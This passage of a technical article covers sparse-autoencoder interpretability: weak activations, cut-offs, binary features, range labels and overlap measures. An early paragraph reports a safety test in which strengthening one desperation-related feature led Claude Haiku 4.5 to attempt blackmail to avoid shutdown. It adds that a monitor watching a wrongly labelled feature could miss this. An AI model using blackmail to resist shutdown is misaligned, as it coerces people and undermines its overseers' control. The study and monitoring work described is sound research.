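| Top examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples alone were hardly better than guessing. The researchers had chosen features that looked alike, so the result overstates the problem for features in general. They also multiplied activations by negative numbers, which changes the internal state more than ablation does. Still, a label written from top examples seems to be weak evidence about which of several similar features will change the model's behaviour.

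Goel and colleagues found the same problem in a safety test. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to be about desperation, but only one was connected to later features about acting on desperation. Strengthening that feature led the model to attempt blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but strengthening the others did not. Someone who monitored one of the others because its label mentioned desperation could miss the behaviour.

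### Replacing activations with predictions from labels

The most demanding test is to run the model on activations predicted from the labels. If the labels describe everything that matters, the model should work about as well as before. *Automated Interpretability* describes how OpenAI used this idea for single neurons in 2023, replacing their real activations with simulated ones.

For any feature or group of features, one can summarise the result as

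$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{rise in loss with predicted activations}}{\text{rise in loss with all activations at zero}}$$

If R is 1, the labels preserve the whole effect. If R is 0, the predictions are no better than switching the features off, and if it is negative, they are worse.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this with a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at each token. Given a feature's label and a passage, Llama 3 8B predicted the feature's activation at the last token on a scale from 0 to 10. Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

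Llama predicted far too many strong activations, so the researchers rescaled the predictions for each feature to roughly match the distribution of its real activations, then kept only the 32 largest at each token. Even so, replacing all the features with these predictions raised the loss by about as much as setting the transcoder's output to zero, so R was close to 0. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder.

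When the researchers used predictions to replace only the features that had the best detection scores, the results were slightly better than when they set those features to zero. Replacing a random selection of features did worse. Predictions also did better than zeroing when the researchers rescaled them to the empirical distribution of activations, and they expected a larger calibration sample to help.

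False alarms were the main problem. Around 80% of inactive features were correctly predicted to be inactive, which left roughly 6,500 false alarms at each token. Rescaling removed most of these, but it also removed many correct predictions. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave about 330 false alarms per token, ten times the number of features that are really active. Accuracy would need to reach about 99.9% for false alarms not to outnumber real firings.

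Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, and a stronger model might make better use of the same labels. The experiment also replaced weak and strong activations together, so it can't show how much of the damage came from weak firings that the labels didn't describe. A follow-up could use predicted values for a feature's strong firings and real values for its weak ones, and then the reverse. It should leave the feature at zero wherever the feature's real activation is zero, so that false alarms don't obscure the difference.

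## What to do with weak activations

When a label fits only a feature's strong activations, researchers can discard the weak ones, train the autoencoder to produce fewer of them, remove activation strength, or describe the weak activations separately.

### Zeroing activations below a cut-off

The simplest option is to set all activations below a chosen cut-off to zero after training. Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that this can make weak activations more specific without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. They gave no figures, but the result is plausible because weak activations usually account for very little of a feature's energy. The effect on the model's predictions may be larger, since removing half the active features in Pythia-70M noticeably raised the loss.

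A single cut-off for the whole dictionary can discard most of one feature's activations and few of another's. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a feature as present only when its activation exceeds the median of all positive activations in its autoencoder. Suppose two features fire equally often, with exponentially distributed activations that average 1 and 10. Their pooled median is about 1.8, so the cut-off keeps about one in six of the first feature's activations and five in six of the second's. A cut-off at a fixed percentile of each feature's own activations would keep the same share of both, but it would also keep some very small contributions from the first feature.

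Cut-offs also don't transfer between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* required a feature's maximum activation to exceed 0.1 in Pythia-160M but 100 in Apertus-8B, because the two models' activations have very different scales.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, used an activation cut-off to select passages for labelling. Raising the cut-off improved the interpretability scores but left fewer features with enough passages. They settled on 15 and dropped features with fewer than four passages. This left more than 4,000 features in their own autoencoder, which draws on several layers of the model, but only about 200 in another multi-layer design. They suspect a lower cut-off would have suited the second design better.

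Raising the cut-off changed which features and passages were scored, so the higher scores don't mean that the labels described the same features better. A study that uses a cut-off should therefore report how many features and firings it removed.

### An alarm for code errors

The cost of a cut-off is easiest to see in the "code error" alarm that Aizi discussed in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*.

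The feature's "code error" label has good support. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero, array overflows and invalid function inputs. These tests show that the feature responds to a wide range of errors, but they don't measure what share of its weak activations are on correct code. Aizi wrote that the feature fires on many things other than code errors, but gave no count.

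Suppose, for illustration, that such a feature fires 10,000 times in 10 million tokens. Of these firings, 2,000 are on real errors, with exponential activations that average 2, and 8,000 are on other text, with an average of 0.5. For a cut-off *c*, the numbers of correct and false alarms are

$$\text{correct} = 2{,}000\,e^{-c/2} \qquad \text{false} = 8{,}000\,e^{-2c}$$

| Cut-off | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Error firings missed |
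|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1,558 | 2,943 | 35% | 22% |
| 1 | 1,213 | 1,083 | 53% | 39% |
| 2 | 736 | 147 | 83% | 63% |
| 3 | 446 | 20 | 96% | 78% |

The best cut-off depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *m* times as costly, the total cost is lowest at

$$c = \frac{\ln(16/m)}{1.5}$$

for *m* up to 16. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the best cut-off is about 1.85. If a miss is ten times as costly, it falls to about 0.31, and the alarm then goes off falsely more than 4,000 times. Above 16, the alarm should respond to every firing.

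An alarm for whole transcripts is also more likely to go off falsely on longer transcripts, because each extra token is another chance for a false firing. With no cut-off, a 2,000-token transcript without errors would contain 1.6 false firings on average. If these were scattered at random, about 80% of such transcripts would set off the alarm. A cut-off of 2 would lower that to about 3%.

Missed firings may be less of a problem for transcripts, since one error can cause several firings. The real feature fires almost continuously from the misspelled variable onward. If an error caused five independent firings, a cut-off of 2 would miss 63% of the firings but only about 10% of the errors. Firings on the same error are probably not independent, so the share of errors missed would be higher.

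No cut-off can recover errors on which the feature never fires. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of code error, so an alarm would probably need several features. One of Aizi's co-authors worried in the comments that weak activations of several features might together represent deception or a code error. In that case, applying a cut-off to each feature could make the alarm miss the problem.

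Another way to make transcripts manageable is to train an autoencoder on the model's internal state averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Der, Kamath and Thompson at Anthropic tried this in the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, where they note that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations. If 50 features are active at a time, averaging leaves 50 activations to read in a 500-token turn instead of 25,000.

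In one turn, the model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the turn-averaged features described a turn more completely in 77% of comparisons. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

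Averaging activations across a turn is better for seeing what the turn is about than for finding a detail in it. A concept present at one token in 500 adds only a five-hundredth of its strength to the average, so averaging could easily miss a single code error.

### Training for fewer weak firings

Discarding weak activations after training leaves an autoencoder that learned to rely on them. Another option is to change the training, and the usual penalty on activations is an obvious target because it makes weak firings cheap. Consider one feature with a direction of length one, and let *s* be the activation that would reconstruct its part of the internal state exactly. Training then minimises

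$$(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The penalty can't remove weak activations without also shrinking strong ones. A penalty of strength λ lowers an ideal activation $s$ to $s - \lambda/2$, or to zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, an ideal activation of 10 becomes 9.5, and one of 0.6 becomes 0.1. Raising λ to 2 would eliminate the weak activation but lower the strong one to 9.

A penalty on the number of firings avoids this. If the penalty is λ for each firing, regardless of its strength, the feature should fire only when $s^2$ is greater than λ, and then at full strength. With λ = 1, an activation of 10 stays at 10 and one of 0.6 becomes zero.

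JumpReLU can produce this pattern. It leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$J_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1, values of 3 and 0.1 become 3 and 0. Subtracting 1 from an ordinary ReLU feature's offset would also remove the weaker value, but it would lower the stronger one to 2. However, training can't adjust the threshold θ with an exact gradient, because a tiny change in θ usually changes nothing and occasionally switches a firing on or off, so researchers have to use an approximation.

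A compromise is to penalise the square root of each activation, as the post on removing low activations from Pythia-70M proposes in its title. The penalty on an activation of 0.01 is then 10% of the penalty on an activation of 1, instead of the usual 1%.

TopK also removes many weak activations, but it sets no minimum value. With *k* = 2, a token with values of 9, 4 and 3 loses the 3, while a token with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 keeps the 0.6 and the 0.5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that exactly *k* features per token is probably not ideal, since some tokens need more than others.

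One way to check for shrinkage is to fix which features are active and then find the activations that give the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the actual activations in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders.

Their token patterns for GPT-2 features also suggest that TopK produces fewer spurious firings. With the same number of features and a similar number active per token, TopK's recall was more than 1.5 times ReLU's, and its precision was at least 0.9 times ReLU's. The recall test used mostly weak firings, so the higher recall suggests that more of TopK's weak firings fit the same pattern as the feature's other firings, at least for features simple enough to describe with token patterns.

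Another test suggests that there isn't much useful information below the cut-off in TopK autoencoders. When Gao and colleagues kept slightly more than *k* activations after training, reconstruction improved a little, but it got much worse when they kept many more. Training with several values of *k* at once fixed this, so the problem comes from the training rather than from weak activations themselves.

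Training a ReLU autoencoder with a small penalty and applying TopK or JumpReLU afterwards sometimes worked better than reaching the same sparsity with a larger penalty. This fits the calculation above, since a small penalty shrinks strong activations less. Applying a cut-off after training is therefore reasonable for an existing ReLU dictionary.

But TopK doesn't solve the problem. Quirke and colleagues used TopK for all their non-binary dictionaries, including the transcoder that produced the docstring feature with incoherent weak activations. They therefore tried a more drastic change.

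### Making features either on or off

Quirke and colleagues suspected that autoencoders hide uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each activation. They removed that possibility in 2025 by setting every activation that survives TopK to 1:

$$\hat{y} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the value for feature *i* before this step, and the bracket equals 1 if that value is positive and 0 otherwise. So each feature adds either its whole direction to the output or nothing. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so during training the researchers used the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

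Fixing the strength makes reconstruction harder. Suppose a concept appears equally often at strengths 2 and 10. An ordinary feature can match both, while a binary feature does best by always adding 6, which gives a squared error of 16 each time. Other features can correct some of this error, but they count toward the *k* features that can be active.

Most of the experiments compared binary and ordinary transcoders for SmolLM2 135M, with three training runs for each setting. From each type, the researchers took 100 features in each of four layers, 400 in all, and had Llama 3.1 label them from 40 passages. Llama then judged 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages per feature. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

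$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct detections}}{2 \times \text{correct detections} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Quirke and colleagues chose F1 because features are off far more often than on. But half the test passages activated the feature, so the score doesn't reflect precision in ordinary text.

When every feature counted equally, binary features matched or beat ordinary ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every value of *k*. But they explained less of the variance, and inserting them into the model raised its prediction loss more.

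More of the binary features also fired very often. In layer 9, the most frequent one fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. The very frequent features tended to have poor labels, and in one example the marked tokens followed no recognisable pattern. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each feature fires, binary features often scored lower than ordinary ones.

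The larger SmolLM2 1.7B gave a different result, which the study reports only in an appendix. The table shows F1 scores averaged over four layers.

| Score | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features weighted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, features weighted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

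Weighting reduced the binary features' lead on detection, but they stayed ahead on both tests. This comparison used a single training run, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on the small model. Still, it shows that binary features don't always lose their advantage, and more runs on larger models would be worthwhile.

Quirke and colleagues picked a binary feature whose label, about searching, had perfect scores on both tests. The label described the feature's firings well, but the feature had poor sensitivity. It fired on some uses of words such as "search", "looking" and "quest" and not on others in the same passages. The tests didn't reveal this because random inactive passages rarely mention searching.

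In tests of whether a few features could identify a known concept, binary features scored about 2 to 7 points higher than ordinary features in three of the four layers, and about 5 points lower in the first.

Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary features for most purposes. They suggest mixing them with ordinary ones, because some concepts are either present or absent and others come in degrees.

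### Whether polysemanticity moves elsewhere

The researchers explain the very frequent features by suggesting that information usually found in weak activations had moved into them. They suspect that polysemanticity can't be eliminated, only moved, but acknowledge that they can't prove this.

A theory published in 2026 bears on this suggestion. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe an autoencoder with three quantities. The rate is the average number of active features, the distortion is the reconstruction error, and polysemanticity measures how far each feature's direction is from the nearest single concept:

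$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell} \cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

Here $\hat{v}_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $v_\ell$ is the direction of concept ℓ, and *m* is the number of features. A feature that points along one concept contributes 0, and a feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

Their most general result is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate for a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion for a given rate, because it only removes autoencoders from consideration.

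How much monosemanticity costs depends on which concepts occur together. Take three concepts, *i*, *j* and *k*, and an autoencoder with only two features. It can give *j* and *k* a feature each and ignore *i*, or it can give *k* one feature and use the other for *i* and *j* together. Under the simplified conditions of the theory, the second choice has the lower error when

$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i)$$

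Training will favour the mixed feature if *i* is present in more than half the cases where *j* is, for example if *j* occurs at 10% of tokens (6% with *i* and 4% without).

This supports part of the explanation by Quirke and colleagues. If binary features are less polysemantic, the theory gives a reason to expect worse reconstruction at the same *k*, which is what they found. The theory still leaves open the possibility of eliminating polysemanticity. In the simplified model, an autoencoder with a separate feature for every concept can reconstruct everything if it has enough features and can use enough of them at once. For some data, eliminating polysemanticity need not worsen reconstruction at the same *k* at all.

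The theory also can't confirm that polysemanticity moved into frequent features. Its concepts are either present or absent, so it has no weak activations to suppress. Its measure, *P*, also counts every feature equally, however often the feature fires. If 10 of 10,000 features were equal mixtures of two concepts and the rest were pure, *P* would be 0.0005, even if those ten fired on half of all tokens.

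A direct test would be to find tokens where ordinary features fire weakly and their labels don't fit, then check whether the very frequent binary features are unusually active on those tokens. If they are no more active than usual, the information probably didn't move in the way the researchers suggest.

Mencattini and colleagues also used their theory to question automated label scores. They reasoned that a good measure should show less polysemanticity when an autoencoder is allowed to use more features and make larger errors. The automated label score moved in the wrong direction in 89% of the pairs of TopK autoencoders they compared for Gemma. If they are right, the scores for binary features may not measure polysemanticity well either.

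However, the theorem concerns the least polysemantic autoencoder possible within given limits, and ordinary training doesn't search for it. A real autoencoder with looser limits could be more polysemantic, in which case the label score would be correct. The audit is a reason to be cautious about label scores, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Labels for activation ranges

The remaining option is to keep the weak activations and describe them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) did an early version of this for image models. It divided a neuron's activations into ranges and described each range with a logical formula such as "sky or blue".

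*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that develops this method, reports that the descriptions were good throughout the activation range and that the lower ranges also affected the network's predictions. But in one of the ranges, most neurons received nearly the same description, usually a combination of colours and backgrounds. Such a description can be accurate but barely distinguish one neuron from another. A label for weak activations should therefore score higher than the weak-activation labels of other features, not just higher than chance.

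Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested whether ranges have separate effects in language models. For texts about one concept, they calculated a neuron's average activation μ and standard deviation σ, and assigned the concept the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

They then tried to stop the model from recognising the concept by setting the most relevant neurons to zero, either everywhere or only within this range. In Llama 3.2 3B, they changed 30% of the neurons in one layer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

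| Dataset | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Wikipedia categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The range method removed the target concept as well as the whole-neuron method did, and it damaged the other concepts less. On news topics, it raised perplexity from 7.0 to 8.0, while the whole-neuron method raised it to 12.8. But the other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points, so the ranges overlapped a good deal.

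Ranges this wide easily produce such overlap. If two concepts have the same spread and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the range for the first contains 69% of the activations for the second. The averages have to be five standard deviations apart for that share to fall below 1%.

Haider and colleagues report the same advantage for sparse autoencoder features, and so do Fereidouni and colleagues (2026). Both studies used categories chosen in advance, so they show that activation ranges carry meaning. They don't show that a language model can write a good label for each range.

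Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gave each neuron or feature several labels. They collected 1,000 text excerpts for each neuron or feature, sorted them into five groups by meaning, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. They scored each label by how often text written from it activated the neuron or feature more than unrelated text did, with 0.5 being chance.

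| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | One label from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Scoring the best of five labels gives an unfair advantage over scoring a single label. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The neurons' own labels scored well above that, so several labels probably help for these neurons. For sparse autoencoder features, even the best of five was no better than a single label from the earlier method.

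All the excerpts came from the top 1% of average activations, so the test can't show whether several labels would help with weak activations. The same method could group and label excerpts from lower deciles. It would make sense to check first, using intruder detection, whether those excerpts have anything in common, because the method will form five groups either way and a language model will write a label for each.

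An alternative that takes less work is to keep one label and state the activation range in which it holds. The Arabic-script feature could be labelled "Arabic script: 98% of firings above 5, about 25% near zero", and the docstring feature "text inside Python docstrings in the top seven deciles, no clear pattern below". This requires a score for each decile and the activation at each cut-off, but no new labelling.

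A range label such as "strong on skiing, weak on dogs" helps to explain an activation whose strength is known. Like other broad labels, it is less useful for searching new text, because the search will also return every passage about dogs on which the feature is off.

### Comparing texts by their active features

Some analyses don't use labels at all but can still go wrong because of weak activations. For example, researchers can compare two texts by which features they activate. If *A* and *B* are the sets of active features, the overlap is

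$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. An activation of 0.1 counts as much as an activation of 10, so weak, accidental activations can have a large effect on the score.

Weak activations can also make long texts look more alike than short ones. Suppose every feature fires accidentally on one token in 1,000, and a feature counts as active if it fires anywhere in the text. Two unrelated texts of 100 tokens each would overlap by about 5%, while two unrelated texts of 700 tokens each would overlap by about 34%.

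One way to reduce this effect is to weight the overlap by activation. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the strengths of feature *i* in the two texts, the weighted version is

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Suppose two texts both activate one feature at strength 8, and ten other features activate at 0.2 in only one of the texts. The overlap between the texts is 9% if every active feature counts equally and 80% if features are weighted by activation strength.

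Researchers at Anthropic faced this question when they compared English texts with their French translations. In the September 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee reported that the overlap in active features increased with text length. Spurious weak firings could explain this, as could features unrelated to meaning, such as ones that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and it might be similar in both languages.

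To find out, they compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then only the last. First and last sentences are about the same length on average, so accidental firings should produce about the same overlap in both. If the model builds up a fuller representation, the last sentences should overlap more, and they usually did.

A second comparison makes it unlikely that accidental firings become more common later in a text, whatever its length. When Jermyn and Gurnee paired unrelated English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. If accidental firings became more common, or if features tracked position, the last sentences should have overlapped more even in unrelated texts. The researchers concluded that the growing overlap between translations reflects the model's richer understanding later in the text. They describe the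 work as preliminary, but both comparisons support this conclusion.
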